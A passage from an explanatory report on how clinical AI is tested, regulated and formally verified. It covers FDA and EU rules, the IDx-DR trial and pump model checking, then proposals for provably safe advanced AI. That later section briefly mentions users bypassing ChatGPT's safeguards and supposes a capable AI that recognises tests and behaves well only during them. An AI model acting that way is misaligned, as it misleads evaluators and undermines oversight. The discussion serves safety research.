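| Death rate in the records | 25% | 16% |
| Death rate if all 200 had this treatment | 17.5% | 25% |

The drug helps every kind of patient, but the records make it look harmful. If a model takes its probabilities from these records, the checker will correctly compute from the model that withholding the drug is the best policy and that 84% of patients will then survive, although in reality only 75% would.

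The importance of the previous fluid dose may be a sign of the same problem. The dose partly reflects how ill the doctor thought the patient was, as an antibiotic order did in the original Epic alarm.

Sparse data cause a different error. About 700 groups and 25 treatments give some 17,500 combinations, and doctors will have tried many of them rarely or never. Suppose three patients in a group received an unusual treatment and all survived. The estimated death rate is zero, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 63%. Searching for the best policy makes this error worse because the search favours treatments that happened to look good in a few patients.

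Modellers can exclude rare treatments or give the checker a range for each probability instead of a single number. A range can allow for small samples, but it accounts for confounding only if it is also wide enough to cover the effects of unrecorded differences between patients. Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who receives the treatment. Gross acknowledges that the groups lose clinical detail and that the old records may not reflect current practice, and stresses that nobody should use the benchmark to guide care.

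### Testing relations between predictions

A hospital usually can't inspect a proprietary model's weights, but it can run the model on altered records. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes one part of a record and checks that the prediction moves in the expected direction. This can reveal predictions that contradict each other, even when the patient's actual outcome is unknown.

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 such relations for intensive care. One is that the predicted risk of death must not fall when lactate rises above 4 mmol/L. Another is that changing a patient's recorded race must not change the predicted risk of sepsis. The researchers drew most of the relations from clinical guidelines, but clinicians have not yet reviewed the set, and nobody has run it on intensive-care data.

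Their pilot study used a simpler set of 303 heart patients. They trained three models and tested five relations on 61 patients whom they had held back. The table gives the share of these patients for whom each model broke a relation:

| Change to the record | Expected effect on risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 5 years older | No decrease | 0% | 33% | 39% |
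| Blood pressure, 15 mmHg higher | No decrease | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol, 30 mg/dL higher | No decrease | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression, 1 unit more | No decrease | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | No change | 87% | 64% | 28% |

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood supply. All three models had good discrimination, scoring from 0.85 to 0.90, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on the usual score and still behave in medically implausible ways.

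A data error may explain many of these violations. In the original version of this data set, 139 of the 303 patients (46%) have heart disease and 54% don't. The pilot reports that 54.5% have it, which suggests the labels may have been reversed. If so, the models learned to predict the absence of heart disease, and a higher ST depression should lower their output. Discrimination would not reveal the mistake, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels scores just as well. The relations would then have detected a serious fault, but a different one from the fault the researchers describe.

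The relations can also be too strict, like the property for febrile infants. Heart disease risk differs between men and women, so an accurate model may fail the test that swaps a patient's sex.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of every blood pressure value, turning 130 into −130, and retrained the models. Discrimination fell by at most 0.007. The test software detected the fault only because a filter for impossible values rejected all 61 patients. A range check on the inputs would have caught it without any relation.

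A test that finds no errors covers only the patients and sizes of change the tester tried. It also doesn't measure timing, so a sepsis alarm could respond correctly to lactate, age and blood pressure and still go off too late.

### Testing a controller on simulated patients

For an artificial pancreas, engineers can also simulate the whole closed loop. The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, uses differential equations to describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. It has virtual adults, adolescents and children with different characteristics.

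In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) used it to demonstrate a tool for statistical model checking, which estimates how often a property holds by running many simulations. They required at least a 99.9% chance that glucose would stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a whole day, and less than a 0.1% chance that it would ever fall below 60. They simulated 1,000 days with three meals each, varying six patient characteristics and the noise in the glucose sensor.

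The controller failed for patients who respond strongly to insulin and absorb carbohydrates quickly. For them, the probability of glucose exceeding 180 mg/dL after a meal was 4.3%. The researchers reduced the controller's gain, which determines how much insulin it gives in response to a high reading, from 0.05 to 0.038 units per mg/dL. They report that this made it safe for the entire range of patients. This is surprising because less insulin would normally make high readings worse, but it could help if the controller had been overreacting and causing glucose to swing.

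A thousand runs are also too few to support such a strict claim. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three. The general formula in *SENTIL* gives about 1.8 million runs for estimating any probability to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The researchers spread the simulated cases evenly over the plausible range of each characteristic, which is a good way to find weak spots. But real patients cluster around some values, so a 4.3% failure rate in one region doesn't mean that 4.3% of patients would have a problem.

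All of this depends on whether the virtual patients behave like real ones. According to Kushner and colleagues, researchers refined equations of this kind in studies where people ate food containing a chemical tracer, which helps distinguish the meal's glucose from glucose released by the liver. The simulator's developers have also compared its glucose curves with those of people in a clinical trial. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal trials of new controllers, but accepting the simulator doesn't mean approving any controller tested on it.

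Matching the curves of a group is easier than predicting those of one person. Kushner and colleagues note that attempts to fit such equations to individual patients have had limited success, because the equations have many unknown parameters and include quantities that are hard or impossible to measure. This is one reason researchers turned to neural networks. The seven quantities that Quansah and Bonnah varied do not include exercise or illness, which can change how a person responds to insulin.

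## What medical device regulators accept as evidence

In the United States, a company that wants to sell AI software for diagnosis or treatment often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software as a medical device. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most took the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. Some software falls outside the FDA's authority, including certain tools that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice.

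### Verification and validation as legal duties

FDA's quality rules have long required manufacturers of many devices to both verify and validate a design. As printed in GPO (2014), the rules required verification to confirm that "the design output meets the design input requirements". Inputs are written requirements, such as a pump's maximum flow, and outputs are the drawings and code that should meet them. Validation had to ensure that devices "conform to defined user needs and intended uses".

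In training slides, FDA describes validation as establishing that a device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses. A proof that a network meets its specification can therefore serve as verification but not as validation. FDA's old rule let manufacturers choose their method of verification, but it required validation to include tests of production units in actual or simulated use.

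A revised rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. It replaces most of the old text with ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, shows that the definitions now come from ISO 13485 and a companion standard, ISO 9000. ISO 9000 defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The duties to verify and validate are therefore much the same as before.

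Earlier examples show why a device needs both verification and validation. A vancomycin controller that gives almost no drug would pass verification against an overdose limit, but validation would show that it is useless. By contrast, two of the glucose networks matched the safer network on patients' data but failed a formal check.

Unlike FDA, machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean the stage at which they compare versions of a model and adjust its settings, using data set aside from training. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks manufacturers to avoid this usage in their applications. The difference matters because a developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on a "validation set" has partly selected for luck. FDA counts that work as development and uses "test data" for the data that support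 verification and validation afterwards.

### What FDA recommends for AI devices

This guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, although some accounts describe it as final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. On 1 October 2026, FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next twelve months, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A different guidance with a very similar title, on planned changes to AI devices, became final in August 2025. Neither guidance is binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

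Much of the draft concerns ground truth, which FDA calls the reference standard, meaning the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. If clinicians supply it, the manufacturer should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw and how often they disagreed, and explain how it handled unclear or missing results. The choice of reference standard can matter a lot, as it did for the sepsis alarm, whose measured performance depended heavily on who counted as having sepsis.

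The test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and the developers should not have access to the test data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results for subgroups, such as sex, age, race, hospital and brand of camera, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. For example, a test that detects 92% of cases in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the rest still detects 90% overall. However, FDA doesn't expect the study to be large enough for firm conclusions about a subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a claim about it. If the smaller group in this example had 20 cases, its 72% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

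The FDA usually evaluates the main results by their 95% confidence intervals, and generally does not accept conclusions based only on the best estimate. The intervals have to account for repeated measurements on the same patient. Suppose a device detects disease in 90% of 1,000 images. If each image comes from a different patient, the margin of error is about 2 points. If the images come from 100 patients with ten nearly identical images each, the margin is about 6 points, because ten such images provide little more information than one.

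When a doctor makes the final decision, how well the doctor and the device perform together may matter more than how well the model performs alone. For image-reading aids, manufacturers typically run a reader study, which compares doctors' results with and without the device. FDA also recommends testing whether users can find, understand and apply the information the device gives them, which a proof about the network's output cannot establish.

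The draft's section on validation and its appendix on performance studies don't mention formal proof, whereas in aviation, DO-333 sets out how formal analysis can replace some tests. But FDA does ask manufacturers to assess robustness to foreseeable changes in the inputs, and notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, light intensity and random noise. A proof of robustness to brightness shifts could support that assessment if the manufacturer persuaded reviewers that the range of shifts was realistic and that the proof applied to the program it intended to sell.

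### The trial behind an autonomous eye test

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and early treatment can often prevent it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of a patient's eyes to decide whether to refer the patient, without a specialist interpreting them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report its main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

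The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after a short training course. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina's layers, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The disease counted as present if at least one eye had more than mild retinopathy or swelling near the centre of the retina. The researchers set thresholds in advance: 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without it that the system clears).

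| | System detected disease | System cleared patient |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 |

These counts, for the 819 participants with complete results, give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients. After adjusting for that, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could still be below 85%. One method in FDA's 2025 draft is to show that the lower end of the interval exceeds the manufacturer's goal. Under that method, this result would support a goal of 80% but not of 85%.

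The system also gave no result for about 4% of participants, or about 33 people, because their images were not good enough. The FDA warns in the draft that a quality filter can make a device look more accurate by discarding difficult cases, and recommends recalculating the results as if the device had misclassified every discarded case. At worst, if all 33 people had the disease, sensitivity would drop to 173 out of 231, or 75%. That figure overstates the danger to patients, because a clinic that gets no result can send the patient to a specialist, while a clinic that gets a wrong all-clear has no reason to.

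There is no formula for "more than mild retinopathy", just as there is none for "is a 7", so a solver could not have replaced this trial. But the trial used only one type of camera and measured agreement with expert graders at a single visit. It did not measure whether referred patients went to a specialist or kept their sight, or how the system would perform years later. A patient with another eye disease could also be correctly cleared of retinopathy and still need treatment.

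In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. This is evidence of a benefit that accuracy figures can't show, but the trial didn't measure how many people kept their sight.

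### Formal methods for infusion pumps

Formal methods have had a clearer role in devices that follow written rules, such as infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a programmed rate. From 2005 to 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the problems involved software. In 2010 the agency offered to analyse manufacturers' pump code before they applied for authorisation, and it supported research on open models of how a safe pump should behave.

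One of these models describes a pump for patient-controlled pain relief, which gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011), Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, a team that included FDA staff, translated the model into timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's states with clocks that control when it may move from one to another. They then used a model checker called UPPAAL to check the possible sequences of events against FDA's list of safety requirements.

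For example, suppose a pump must wait ten minutes between extra doses. The model starts a clock at each dose, and the property to check is that no new dose begins before the clock reaches ten minutes. A tester might press the button repeatedly and see the pump refuse every time, but the model checker also covers presses after an alarm, a pause or a restart. If a restart erases the record of the last dose, the checker returns a sequence of events that ends in two doses a minute apart.

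Kim and colleagues then generated code from the verified model, added the parts that connect it to the hardware, and ran it on a real pump. Because the proof covered only the model, they also tested whether the finished code behaved the same way.

Theorem provers can also examine a pump's controls. Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), another team with FDA members, modelled a real device's user interface in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*. They found several design faults that could have had severe consequences, and used the model to generate test inputs to confirm the faults on the device itself.

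In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, FDA recommended a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. FDA did not require a formal proof before a pump could be sold, but a proof can support one of the claims, alongside hardware tests and studies of how nurses use the pump.

### Evidence in proportion to the risk

FDA has a more detailed method for judging physical and physiological models, such as equations for blood flow or simulated patients. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), it asks how much a decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that helps choose a size for a bench test needs less evidence than one that replaces a study in patients. The manufacturer verifies that the program solves its equations correctly and validates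 the equations against measurements.

This guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models, but its logic applies well to the environment model behind a proof. The vancomycin theorem depends entirely on a one-compartment model, and an error could lead to an overdose, so the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. By this logic, the developers would need measured drug levels from patients like the intended ones before anyone relied on the theorem.

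The same reasoning helps determine which hazards suit proof:

| Hazard | What a proof could establish | What tests or patients would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Pump gives too much drug | The commanded dose never exceeds the programmed limit | Whether the limit is safe for this kind of patient |
| Air enters the tube | The pump stops within a set time of the sensor's signal | Whether the sensor detects the air |
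| Doses come too close together | No sequence of events bypasses the waiting time | Whether the waiting time still allows enough pain relief |
| Classifier misses a disease | Small changes in brightness don't alter the answer | Whether the answer matches the diagnosis |

In the first three rows, an engineer can write the requirement using quantities that the machine controls or records. Proof is especially useful here because dangerous sequences may be too rare to appear in a trial of a few hundred patients. In diagnosis, by contrast, the correct answer depends on the patient's body. A claim that the device improves health also has to be tested with patients, because the result depends partly on what doctors and patients do with the output.

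### Gaps in the evidence from patients

Many AI devices reach the market without published patient studies. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues examined 521 FDA authorisations in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024). They found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 devices had results from randomised trials. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals can't assess it.

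Recalls suggest that missing clinical validation matters. Lee, Patel and colleagues linked 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Sixty of the devices (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, but they may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a study would have prevented the recalls. A recall can also be a software correction rather than removal from the market.

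Software updates have long caused faults in medical devices. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), FDA reports that software failures caused 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after initial production. The figures predate modern AI, but retraining a network can change every weight at once, which makes the effects of an update hard to confine.

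A manufacturer can rerun a verification solver on each new version of the network, often in minutes, whereas a new clinical study can take months. The solver would detect an update that broke a dose limit, but not a fall in diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy can fall even without an update if a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients.

FDA therefore recommends in the 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers monitor performance after release, including changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour. It generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices, but it can make one a condition of authorisation for a new type of device or a high-risk one. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, one group that commented on the draft complained that FDA had not clearly outlined mechanisms for monitoring, such as periodic reports or outside audits.

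The disagreement continued after FDA asked in September 2025 how to measure real-world performance and received more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, MedTech Dive reports. Medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for reporting. If monitoring were required, someone would also have to establish the true diagnosis for at least a sample of patients.

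### Changes approved in advance

US device law traditionally assumes that a product stays much the same after authorisation, and a significant change can require a new application. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. FDA had accepted some of these plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

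In a plan that follows FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

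For an eye test like IDx-DR, a plan might allow retraining the system to work with a second camera model. It could require new images from at least three clinics, graded by the same standard as before, and a sensitivity whose lower confidence limit is at least 80%. If the retrained network did not meet these requirements, the company could not release it under the plan. Adding glaucoma detection would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

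Like a formal specification, such a plan must define success before anyone sees the result, and it protects patients only if the criteria are good. It also needs to limit repeated attempts. Suppose an inadequate version has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The plan can limit this risk by fixing the number of attempts or tightening the threshold for each one. It could also require a solver to re-prove the device's dose limits or interlocks after every update, since luck doesn't affect a proof.

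### Generative AI and the problem of open-ended inputs

FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's app for patients, which speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale. Slides by FDA scientists list "open-ended inputs and outputs" as a reason it is hard to define what a generative AI product is for. Because the inputs are open-ended, engineers also can't specify a useful input range for a proof, and testers can't draw a sample that represents every future conversation.

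On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. It is a discussion paper, which has less formal status than a draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the FDA paper's 26 questions. FDA proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Functions range from those that only inform, which are the least risky, to the most autonomous, which act without a professional's supervision.

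The proposed evaluation resembles medical training, with tests of knowledge followed by supervised practice. The developer first benchmarks the device on reusable sets of questions and cases. Clinical confirmation then uses real patients' records, actors playing patients, or a "shadow" deployment, in which the device runs without affecting care. For some devices, clinical confirmation might require a prospective study.

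Lenz considers these two stages essentially verification and validation under new names. She mainly criticizes FDA for not discussing how a developer should write the requirements that would determine the pass marks. This is the specification problem again, since a benchmark score of 90% is hard to interpret until someone has decided which errors a patient can tolerate.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. By the rule of three, 300 test conversations without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. At 1%, the first 3,000 patients would encounter about 30 serious errors, and the harm would depend on how quickly monitoring detected them. Lenz notes that FDA has made similar suggestions about other devices but has been reluctant to follow them in practice.

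Many developers will build on a general-purpose model from another company. According to Covington, FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, but the model's supplier could voluntarily file information about the model for several manufacturers to cite. The agency also asks how manufacturers would detect and respond to changes the supplier makes. A proof about fixed rules around the model, like those Basu and colleagues checked, would still hold after such a change, but clinical results for the old model might not apply to the new one.

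FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk on two dimensions but opposes testing for general "competency". It wants FDA to evaluate specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under defined conditions of use. This would suit both testers and verifiers, because a narrow task is easier to specify. The Chamber also asks FDA to count the harm of sending patients to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm of missing an emergency. The property for feverish infants in the previous example of clinical rules covered only missed emergencies.

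Health care providers are more concerned about who bears responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is reasonable for faults in the model, which a clinic can rarely inspect. But a developer can't check how well the device works for a particular clinic's patients without that clinic's data.

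### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires verification, validation and a clinical evaluation. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated for the task. The risk class depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause, and software whose errors could lead to death or irreversible harm is in the highest class.

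The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI devices that need such an assessment. It classes them as high-risk and requires, among other things, risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. For diagnostic accuracy, that means testing on patients' data. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices, but the European Commission has since proposed a delay.

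## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe

The proofs described so far cover small networks, written rules and single devices. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that pursue goals on their own, in settings nobody can list in advance, and that may become more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathered several such proposals into one programme. The paper's 17 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett. David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder that set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the approach.

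They argue that tests can't support strong enough claims about such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Their example of a successful test is weaker than they suggest. They write that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing that test, and by the rule of three, the 95% confidence limit is about three failures per million miles.

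### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system adds three components to the AI. The world model, like the environment model in the vancomycin proof, describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally as a limit on risk that society has chosen by public deliberation. The verifier checks the AI against the specification, assuming the world model is accurate, and issues a certificate that others can check. The certificate may be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

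The proposal doesn't require analysing a whole large language model, which no tool can yet do, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. For instance, a language model might propose a schedule for a power grid together with a proof that no line overloads in the world model. A small trusted program checks the proof, and the operators use the schedule only if the proof is valid. As with the clinical rule layer, they don't need to trust the language model.

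Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
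| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
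| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier strong enough. A component at a high level can still be inaccurate. The vancomycin theorem, for example, has a level 9 proof and an equation that any pharmacologist can audit, but the equation is wrong for a patient whose kidneys fail.

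In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the 2023 plan extends the proofs down to the hardware. Each sensor, memory chip and processor would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems, and replace neural networks with ordinary verified programs where they can. Both men also contributed to the more cautious 2024 paper, which accepts limits on probability instead of certainty and presents the approach as part of a portfolio that includes testing.

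### Two versions of a safe DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser turns a sequence of letters into a molecule that could help cure or cause disease. In the ambitious version of this application, an AI system verifies that each requested sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and allows useful ones. The world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

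The paper also suggests synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If a list defines those pathogens, the machine only has to compare strings of letters, and engineers can prove that its program does so correctly. The proof needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

Much of the dispute about the programme comes from confusing these two versions. Critics object that proving harmlessness would require simulating years of a virus's effects in a human body, which is a fair objection to the ambitious version. Defenders who call the programme feasible usually mean the list.

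### Proofs concern a model, not the world

Critics begin by noting that a proof follows from definitions, and a definition of a machine is not the physical machine. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered errors in the program's logic, but not the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths. Self-driving cars have attracted far more money, but no manufacturer can prove that its cars won't crash.

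Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, but the proof still depends on the assumptions being true. Under their own definition, a system is proven safe only relative to the model.

They also suggest including the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

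(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one decision a minute and ε at one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 87% for a day but only about 1% for a month. This rapid decline supports the suggestion to certify a system for short periods and then check it again. But the value of ε has to come from observation, so the proof depends on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on. Showing that ε is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without a modelling error, in conditions like those of actual use.

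Another of their replies is to monitor the world model while the system runs, and to hand control to a simpler backup when the model's predictions fail. This works if the mismatch between model and world appears before the harm and a safe state exists. A car can slow down and stop, and a blood test can reveal failing kidneys before vancomycin reaches a dangerous level, but nobody can recall a virus that has left the laboratory.

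### Modelling bodies and people

In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Critics conclude that no model will soon be able to predict what a new virus does to a patient, let alone what a reader does with a chatbot's answer.

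Conservative models avoid some of the difficulty of predicting what people will do. The modeller lists everything a person might do, and the proof has to cover all of it. Suppose pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in two seconds. A pedestrian 10 metres from its path needs more than three seconds to reach it, so the car can always stop first. But a pedestrian on the pavement, two metres from the path, needs only two-thirds of a second. To keep the guarantee, the car would have to pass at no more than about 12 kilometres per hour.

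So conservative models work for physical motion, though they make cars drive slowly. They fail for advice because a reader might do almost anything with an answer about chemistry or medicine, and a chatbot could only be safe for every possible use by not answering.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must therefore be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's knowledge may also be spread over billions of weights, in a form that no verifier can use.

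### Measuring the starting state

Even a simulation with perfect equations needs starting values, and critics doubt that anyone will measure a living person in enough detail to provide them. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues agree in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. They propose to infer those facts from data, with generous allowances for uncertainty, but give no example of doing this for a human body.

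A better reply comes from engineering, where builders test samples of a beam's steel, estimate the heaviest load and add a safety margin instead of measuring every atom. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade. Defenders add that the laws of physics for everyday conditions are known, and that design rules connect those laws to steel, fluids and circuits.

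This works for things that people design, because engineers can choose materials and shapes that are easy to predict, and can overbuild to suppress effects they can't predict. Defenders argue similarly that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs if programmers write theirs to be verifiable. The approach doesn't work for things that nobody designed, such as an immune system or an electorate. Design rules also rest largely on measurement. Engineers know how water freezes under pressure from experiments, rather than from deriving the result from quantum theory. A failure rate of 0.4% is likewise a very good estimate rather than a proof.

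### Whether the machine matches the proof

If a company supplies a synthesiser with a valid proof, the buyer still has to check that the machine has the circuits and program described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden additions. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't even see the machine. Critics expect that relying on any such proof will require continual physical inspection, which AI companies may refuse and which creates its own security risks.

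In response, the defenders propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that it can no longer identify itself to others. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. With tamper-proof chips, each user would not have to inspect the hardware, but somebody would still have to inspect the factory and the design. The paper compares its certificates with nuclear treaties, in which each side can verify what the other is doing. That comparison supports the critics on this point, because those treaties have relied on on-site inspections.

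Verified infrastructure also does not constrain an AI system that somebody runs elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless everyone adopts it.

### When AI began to write the proofs

In 2024, critics accepted that AI would help with theorem proving, but they expected it to give major support to formal verification only once it was superhuman, which would be too late. For ordinary software, that forecast is already out of date. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, because a language model's mistakes do little damage in this work. A small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, and the model tries again.

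Ten months later, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem reported that the language model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years.

The work began from fuzz tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, and testers run it repeatedly on random and altered inputs to look for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude then wrote a proof in the proof assistant Rocq that covers every input of up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

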